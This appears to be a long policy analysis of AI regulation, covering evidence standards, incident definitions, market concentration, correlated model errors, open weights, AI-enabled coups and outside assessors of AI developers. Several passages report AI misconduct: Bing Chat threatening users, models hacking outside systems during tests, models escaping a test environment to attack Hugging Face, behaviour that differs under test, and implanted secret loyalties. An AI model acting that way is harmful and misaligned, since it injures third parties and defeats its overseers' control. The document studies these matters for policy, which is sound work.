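| EU "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties, or serious harm to property or the environment | The developer | On a literal reading, a break-in that damages nothing physical |
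| California "critical safety incident" | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; or deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | The developer | Stolen weights or an escaped model, if nobody is hurt |

### The argument for waiting

Several prominent people have argued that AI rules in general should meet a high standard of evidence. In his SB 1047 veto letter, Newsom wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asked for a high standard only where policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

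Antitrust history lends some support to waiting for proof of harm. The strict merger rules of the 1960s grew out of a fear of concentration that had little factual basis, and they stopped some mergers that posed no obvious threat.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only when they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing computer systems.

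Suppose that 200 people a year try to make a poison, and that two would succeed using textbooks and search engines, while three would succeed with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's marginal risk is one additional success a year. A regulator who blamed the chatbot for all three would overstate its effect threefold, and might ban a tool that mostly repeats what is in the library.

An experiment would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the usual level of statistical significance. No one will run that experiment with real poisons, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes and much smaller groups. A study that finds no marginal risk may therefore have been too small to detect it.

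An estimate of marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new model raises the success rate by half a percentage point, and officials compare it only with the previous model, eight models can raise the rate from 1% to 5% without any comparison showing a large change. A regulator who uses marginal risk therefore has to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the tools available before chatbots.

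Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a broader objection in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They argued that estimates of the probability of an extreme AI disaster are not meaningful without past data to calibrate them. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure, whether it is reassuring or alarming.

### Why the evidence may be biased

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected most of these calls for evidence and replied to them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but they object that the existing evidence leaves out certain harms, and that a rule that requires proof first will leave them out too.

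The gaps in the evidence begin with disclosure. When Microsoft introduced its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, it sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from the company's mistakes. A rule based on injury would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can readily find and train out openly hostile statements about a group, but models trained this way still associate groups with different traits in subtler ways. Tests can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a study of safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capability.

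Another problem is that a disaster may have no precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. The example is weaker than it seems, because NASA had evidence of the danger and discounted it. Earlier shuttle flights had come back with damage to the seals that failed on Challenger, and engineers had argued against the launch the night before. Better use of that evidence might have been enough to prevent the disaster.

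They also question who does the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen researchers behind the Bommasani article had undisclosed ties to companies. The article was later updated with a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Those ties should have been public from the start, but, like Google's funding of antitrust scholarship, they do not show that money changed anyone's conclusions.

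Casper and colleagues describe biases that mostly hide harm, but some biases may exaggerate it. Newspapers report an AI system's strange behaviour more readily than its ordinary work, and researchers who study catastrophic risk have reasons to find it important. A policymaker who corrected for only one kind of bias could end up with a less accurate estimate of harm.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal does not depend on the size of the bias. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, because that rule would produce the missing evidence.

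Casper and colleagues list 15 such goals. Governments would set up AI institutes and protect whistleblowers. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess risks, commission outside assessments, monitor models after release, and report incidents. They would also document their security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of other developers. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the goals and the United States fully met only one, creating an AI institute.

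The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for model registration, testing and incident reporting, and one of their milestones is a blueprint that matches policy responses to conditions in society. Casper and colleagues complain that that paper did not specify what regulators should do, and they call its milestones unworkably vague. But a government that wrote such a blueprint in detail would find it harder to raise its standard of evidence whenever new evidence appeared.

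Casper and colleagues may underestimate how difficult process rules are to write. The incident rules in Europe and California are process rules, but their definitions depend on injury, so they miss the events officials could learn most from. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers not to describe a product's dangers in email, much as Google taught its staff to avoid the phrase "market share". They expect mandatory records that courts can read to overcome this reluctance to document dangers, but lawyers may produce records that meet the requirement and contain very little useful information.

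### Is AI like tobacco?

Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence about AI with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. They ask readers to guess which of three quotations are about AI. One is from a cancer doctor, who testified to Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues against SB 1047.

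The quotations sound alike, but people who correctly say that evidence is missing use much the same words as people who want to hide it. In 1965, tobacco companies were trying to make the public doubt an established finding. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer since 1950, and the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes the disease in men. In 2024, there was no comparable finding about mass casualties from AI.

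Climate change is a closer match, because the argument in 1990 was also about predicted damage, but climate scientists could base their predictions on well-understood physics. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". She sees no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

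AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco companies in at least one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety, and several industry leaders have called the danger urgent. The comparison fits better on control of information. AI companies hold most of the records of how their models behave, as cigarette makers held their own research, and they decide how much to publish. This is a reason to require more disclosure, but it does not show that people who ask for evidence want delay.

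### An outside reviewer at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outsider can conclude from a developer's own account. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risks from its models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and very unlikely to have severe misalignment it had not noticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment it knew about. It acknowledged, as a limitation of this argument, that models can behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

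*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, describes two changes in what Anthropic reported. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous assessment. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. The gap shows that a developer can lack evidence about its own models without withholding any.

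Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens as models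 become more capable.

On this record, a regulator required to prove that harm was likely would have failed, because the reviewers thought it was not. Anthropic would also have failed if required to prove that its models were safe.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR's reviewers agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. They would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

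In November METR assessed the same kind of risk again, this time with extensive access to private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

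Outside review can also turn up evidence that a company has missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test was connected to the internet by mistake. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records then found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

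Cotra concludes that checking companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate as scientists do, forming hypotheses about the risks and publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible, so that readers can judge the evaluators too.

### Which harms the test can catch

A harm test works best for an injury to one identifiable person. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and the patient is hurt, there is a victim, a date and a medical record. The patient may need the developer's internal documents to prove the cause, but courts can order the developer to disclose them. A judgment also gives other developers a reason to be careful.

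Small harms spread over many people are harder to prove because the victims may not know about them. Suppose an automated lender approves 60% of equally qualified applicants from one group and 55% from another. Among 1,000 applicants from the second group, it rejects 450, about 50 more than it would have at the higher rate, but none of the 450 can tell whether they are among the 50. Only someone with data on all the decisions can find the pattern. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, called rules on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there had not been massive evidence of it. But people harmed in this way cannot supply that evidence themselves. The FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness lets the agency treat a small harm to a large number of people as substantial, so it can act against such harms if it gets the data.

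Harm tests work worst for a gradual loss of human influence. Suppose a government department lets a model draft its decisions, then stops checking most of them, and after some years employs nobody who could make them unaided. Every step may save money and improve the average decision. No one is injured on any particular day, so there is no incident to report to EU or California regulators. The FTC's test would not help either, because customers who chose an automated service can hardly claim that they could not avoid it. The marginal risk of each step is close to zero. By the time the loss is obvious, there may be no similar department still working the old way to compare with.

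A sudden catastrophe is the opposite case, because everybody would see the harm. But the test would apply too late to prevent it, and no developer could compensate the victims of a very large one. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and no AI catastrophe of the size SB 53 describes has followed. If the risk had been the same every month, that record would rule out only a monthly risk above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A 6% monthly risk means a more than even chance of catastrophe within a year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to establish that, and the models have changed a great deal since ChatGPT came out.

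A harm test can still act before a catastrophe if officials accept near misses as evidence that harm is likely. For example, the Hugging Face breach showed that models could escape a test environment and attack an outside company, and officials learned of it because OpenAI told them. LawAI suggests making such reports less risky for the companies that file them, as aviation regulators do by giving people who report safety problems protection from sanctions. The AI Office could begin by treating developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

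## Protecting pluralism, contestability and distributed control in AI

A structural rule does not require proof that anyone was harmed, but officials need a way to tell whether the protected structure exists. Judges could apply the structural presumption in merger cases because lawyers could give them market shares. Measuring pluralism in AI also starts with market shares, but the figures depend considerably on who calculates them.

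### Shares of spending and computing power

Businesses mostly access AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a developer's model. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on business use of AI, *2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of spending on this access, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The three firms' combined share has risen from 88% to 95% in a year.

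Menlo, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. An earlier survey of 100 executives at very large companies by a16z, another venture capital firm, put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending on models. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a third ranking, for platforms that run AI agents. Of 162 companies that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

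| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | 40% | 27% | 21% | 2,770–2,910 |
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,070–4,090 |
| Model spending, executives' forecast for 2026 (The Decoder) | 18% | 53% | 18% | 3,460–3,580 |
| Main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% | At least 1,770 |

The HHI is at the low end of each range if many tiny suppliers share the remaining sales, and at the high end if a single supplier has them all.

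The two investors disagree about who leads, but both sets of figures put the concentration index far above 1,800, the level at which US agencies presume that a sizeable merger is harmful. An index of 4,070 is equivalent to a market with about two and a half equal suppliers. If OpenAI bought Google's API business, the index would rise by 558 points and the deal would be presumptively unlawful. But that presumption covers mergers, and none of the three merged with another in 2026. Customers spent a larger share of their money with Anthropic and a smaller share with Google. An overseer protecting pluralism would have to decide whether to act against a developer that grew because customers liked its models, which is the case Harold Demsetz thought structural rules handled badly.

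By contrast, the agencies would probably not call the ownership of computing power highly concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and Meta's at about a tenth. If no owner outside these five has more than 5%, the index is between about 1,150 and 1,600, which is below the agencies' threshold.

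AI developers can depend on their suppliers even when the index is low. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's main suppliers are Google and Amazon, and Google sells a rival model. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI, and the full deal could cost up to $15 billion a year. An overseer could ask each developer what share of its computing power comes from its largest supplier, whether that supplier competes with it, and how long it could operate without that supplier.

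These shares could change quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. In an illustrative projection from Epoch AI, they would reach about 80% within five years if they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Pluralism is supposed to keep one developer's error from affecting everyone. Regulators cannot tell from market shares whether it does, because different companies may sell models that fail on the same questions.

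*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same one of the three wrong answers 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement linking the two, and market-share data would not have revealed the overlap.

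Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the test behind this comparison, contain an error, and good models would tend to agree on the right answer that the key marks as wrong. The measure also depends on what one counts as chance agreement, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. If instead both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the hard half right with unrelated errors, they would match on 76%. The increase comes only from differences in question difficulty.

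*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) took difficulty into account and still found a large overlap in models' errors. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes are equivalent to about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above 2.6. The same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators.

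An overseer could apply this formula to any group of models, but it uses only the average overlap between pairs. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In one case, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In another, each pair fails together on a different question, which the third model gets right. The overlap between pairs is the same in both cases. Yet a hospital that consulted all three models would get no correct answer to one of the four questions in the first case, and at least one correct answer to every question in the second.

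Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. The 67 models tested, from 21 providers, all failed on the same 17 of 330 hard maths problems, or 5.2%, whereas correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The count is small, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and it varies with the task. The reported experiments cost about $270, so an agency could afford to repeat them for every important use of AI. It would have to keep the questions secret, since developers could otherwise train on them and make their models appear more reliable than they are.

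Overlap also affects people who never use a model. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had chosen applicants at random, almost everyone would have gotten at least one interview. When each employer instead picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

### Can a new developer enter the market?

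Economic contestability, or how easily a rival can enter a market, depends partly on costs. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If AI were a natural monopoly, requiring several developers would mean paying to build the same model several times, and the usual remedy would be to regulate the single firm like an electricity company.

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training them is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. They expected intense competition among the developers behind the leaders. They wanted antitrust authorities to stop a leading developer from extending its power into the products built on its model, and regulators to set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, since competition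 might not ensure them.

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They think the layers and the companies controlling them are stable enough to regulate now, even though models change every few months. They prefer rules set in advance to lawsuits, because waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves in politics as well as in the market. One such rule is structural separation, which keeps the owner of one layer from competing in another. A 1906 US law similarly barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Their other tools are public options, meaning government-backed alternatives to private suppliers, and equal access to essential services.

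Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the leaders cannot keep their advantage for long. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the cost of the research behind it. Newcomers have also overtaken Google, which invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base secures a lasting lead, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

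They give two reasons why following is cheap. First, the cost of training to a given standard halves about every eight months. For a follower six months behind, this cuts the bill by only about 40%, so it cannot explain most of the saving. The second reason, which explains more of it, is that performance rises very slowly with computing power, so a slightly weaker model may need far less computing power.

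Their argument that training costs are modest now looks weaker. They compared a training run of perhaps $1 billion with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion, or under 8%. According to 岳, Menlo puts spending on model development in 2026 at $102.5 billion a year and business spending on using AI at $176.8 billion, a ratio of 58%. The two percentages aren't exactly comparable, because Menlo's development figure includes experiments and unfinished models. But a company that wants to compete with the leaders has to pay for experiments too. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, according to You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

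Evidence on prices and new entrants still supports Goldstein and Salib. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payment records from American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate card company. The average price of processing text with AI models fell 21% in a month. The share of these businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October 2026. Switching also looks easy. Of the businesses, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, or half of those buying AI.

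SpaceXAI is an unusual entrant because its parent company already owned some of the world's largest data centres. Goldstein and Salib also deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, the two layers where Narechania and Sitaraman find the most concentration, so both sides may be right about the layers they study.

Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing for now, partly because the prospect of some market power encourages companies to invest. Waiting is harder to justify if an open market could close suddenly. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) compares AI with the railroads and warns that a collapse in investment could let dominant companies buy their rivals unless regulators act first. A rule against such purchases would do little harm while no one is trying to make them.

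### Open weights and the risk of misuse

Many of the followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These models are a strong form of pluralism because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it even if the developer raises prices, changes policies or goes bankrupt.

Narechania and Sitaraman consider open models an imperfect substitute for other competition. Menlo Ventures reports that open models account for 19% of business use but only 4% of spending, partly because they are much cheaper. American open models are also scarce. 岳 reports that Chinese developers receive 89% of what American businesses spend on open models, with 61% going to the Kimi models alone. The HHI for this spending is about 4,130, slightly higher than for API spending as a whole.

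The safety objection to open weights is that a developer cannot recall them. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed in 2023 that they could remove most of the safety training from one of Meta's open models for under $200. The same year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models may be too dangerous to release this way, and suggested giving outsiders supervised access instead. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in 2024 that few studies had measured how much open models add to what criminals can already do. That year, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open models without restricting them.

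Adding developers makes the world safer from some kinds of failure and less safe from others. Suppose several developers each have a model that could help someone make a weapon, and each has a 1% chance per year of having it stolen. With ten developers, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6% a year. Now suppose each developer overlooks a dangerous flaw 10% of the time, and one warning is enough to alert everybody. Two independent developers would both miss the flaw only 1% of the time.

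Correlated errors remove much of the benefit. At the average correlation Kohli measured, the two developers would both miss the flaw about 4.5% of the time. If the dangerous model's weights were published, no one would need to steal them. Pluralism is therefore easier to defend for models whose misuse would do limited damage, and for assessors, because adding assessors doesn't require more copies of the weights.

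### The right to challenge an automated decision

In law, contestability protects the people that AI systems make decisions about. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law allows them. When it relies on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

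Companies can try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a human who approves whatever the system recommends, but European judges have made this harder. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, after concluding that the human part of the process was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court considered SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores but leaves the decision to the bank. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

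Companies may also refuse to explain their systems by calling them trade secrets. In 2025 the same court held that a person must get an understandable account of the procedure and principles that produced the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims secrecy, a court or regulator weighs that claim. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that rely on certain high-risk systems.

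An overseer can check whether these rights work by measuring how many people appeal, how long they wait, how many succeed, and how often human reviewers reject the machine's recommendations. A reviewer who has approved 10,000 recommendations without changing any is probably not examining them. None of these figures is conclusive. For example, a low success rate may mean that the original decisions were good.

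An appeal also settles only one person's case, so it would not have revealed that employers in the simulated job market were all rejecting the same applicants.

### Who can give the orders?

Distributed control is the hardest condition to measure, because it concerns what a powerful person could do but has not yet tried. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could make distributed control more important. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse.

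The report describes three dangers. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside a developer could give models a secret loyalty, which those models would pass on as they helped build the next generation. A few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. All three dangers assume AI capabilities well beyond those of 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to depend on AI.

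The path to a coup can begin without outright law-breaking or a clear order. In one scenario, an army under pressure to deploy robots quickly buys ones trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. That gap would matter only when the head of state gave an unlawful order. Under a harm test, nothing would count as wrong until then, and after a successful coup there might be no independent court to apply the test.

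Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write rules against helping with coups into the documents that set out how models should behave, and to have several independent groups test whether models follow them. They also want developers to audit models and training data for secret loyalties, share their strongest capabilities with several institutions, and maintain security that holds even against their own senior executives. They recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power.

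Several of these proposals can be turned into checks. An auditor could ask who may change a model's training instructions, who can run a copy without its usual refusals, and whether one person can do either alone. The documented answers may be wrong, so the auditor could test them by having a senior executive try to get such a copy without a second approval. The attempt should also appear in a record that the executive cannot edit.

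Distributing control over AI has drawbacks and limits. Sharing the strongest capabilities with more institutions creates more places to steal them from. Buying from two providers protects an army less than it appears to if both models fail on the same orders. A cap on how many systems one person commands would have to be low, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

The three accept that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that some safeguards, such as government oversight, are outside the leader's control, and that people may never consider a coup unless they see an easy opportunity. Both replies are plausible but untested.

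### OpenAI's board

OpenAI had a structural safeguard of this kind and used it. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its board kept control of the company it created in 2019 to raise money. The directors' legal duty was to a mission of benefiting humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Altman returned in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for the new board found that the directors had acted within their authority and that the dismissal stemmed from a breakdown of trust,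 not from concerns about product safety.

An overseer who read OpenAI's legal documents in October 2023 would have concluded that the board was in charge. The documents were accurate, but they did not show who controlled the staff, money and computers. The directors may have made a poor decision or explained it badly, in which case the employees stopped a mistake. Either way, the employees could overrule the board only because OpenAI could not function without them. Forethought's report warns that this kind of check could be lost when AI systems can do the employees' work.

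In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit own shares but give up control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October removed the limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, which must also consider its public mission. The foundation still appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

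The attorneys general got a better result than the original plan without having to prove that anyone had been hurt, because state law protects a charity's purpose. But at first nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. Anyone checking who has control would have to count the individuals who could say no and consider what each would lose by doing so.

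### Assessors who need the developer's permission

Outside assessors face a similar problem because they are useful only if they see private records, and the developer controls that access. An assessor who expects to be invited back has a reason to soften the findings, and a developer can share many records with a cooperative assessor while still choosing which ones.

METR's access at Anthropic has grown in steps. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages left out of the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In both cases METR depended on Anthropic to supply the evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own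 employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI divided the work among more organisations the next month, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

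| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors with this access | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| What they can see | Employee-like access for six people | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Control over publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information; requests for delay |

Anthropic's arrangement probably makes it harder to hide something from the assessors, because assessors who can look around may find records that nobody thought to give them. OpenAI's arrangement depends less on any one assessor, who might miss a problem or be afraid to report it. METR works at both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect the oversight of two leading developers.

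So far there is little sign that access has made METR timid. It published its criticism of Anthropic's case on misalignment five days after the company announced the new arrangement. Outside funding also lets an assessor risk losing a developer's goodwill, and METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But funding cannot replace access. Neither announcement obliges the company to continue its arrangement if a review seriously damages it, and neither company has yet faced such a review.

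President Trump and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, but the government set a deadline for hiring outside auditors. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by December 31. The accord extends outside review to companies that had announced less of it, and the president's attention makes it awkward to withdraw.

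But the companies will choose their own auditors, and they must hire them a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on January 31, 2027. Without a standard, an auditor can report only on whether a company does what it says it does. Company accounts had the same weakness until the collapse of the energy trader Enron, which also paid its auditor large consulting fees. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors' work. A similar rule for AI could let officials pick the auditor from an approved list, fix the length of the appointment, and require the company to give public reasons for ending it early.

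## When competition and safety conflict: the dispute over a coordinated AI slowdown

On September 12, 2026, leaders of four major AI developers said within a few hours of each other that AI development should slow down. The companies argued that rivalry had become a danger. But antitrust law relies on rivalry to keep such companies in check, and competitors who agree to limit it may break the law even if they want to prevent a disaster.

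### From an essay in June to a joint call in September

The dispute began with Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, which is when an AI system can design and build its own successor. Anthropic reported that by May its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its systems. It did not think recursive self-improvement was inevitable, but it warned that faults that are rare in today's models could become more common as models built their successors, until people lost control of the models.

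Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and expected to slow down itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under its conditions, well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead. Anthropic thought a lab pausing alone would mostly change which company was in front.

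The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the premise that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares the proposed slowdown to arms control and calls it extremely complex.

On July 28, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,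 Nolan (2026) reports that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed checks that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs held back. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories "could just stop". Other critics suspected that established companies wanted rules to keep new competitors out.

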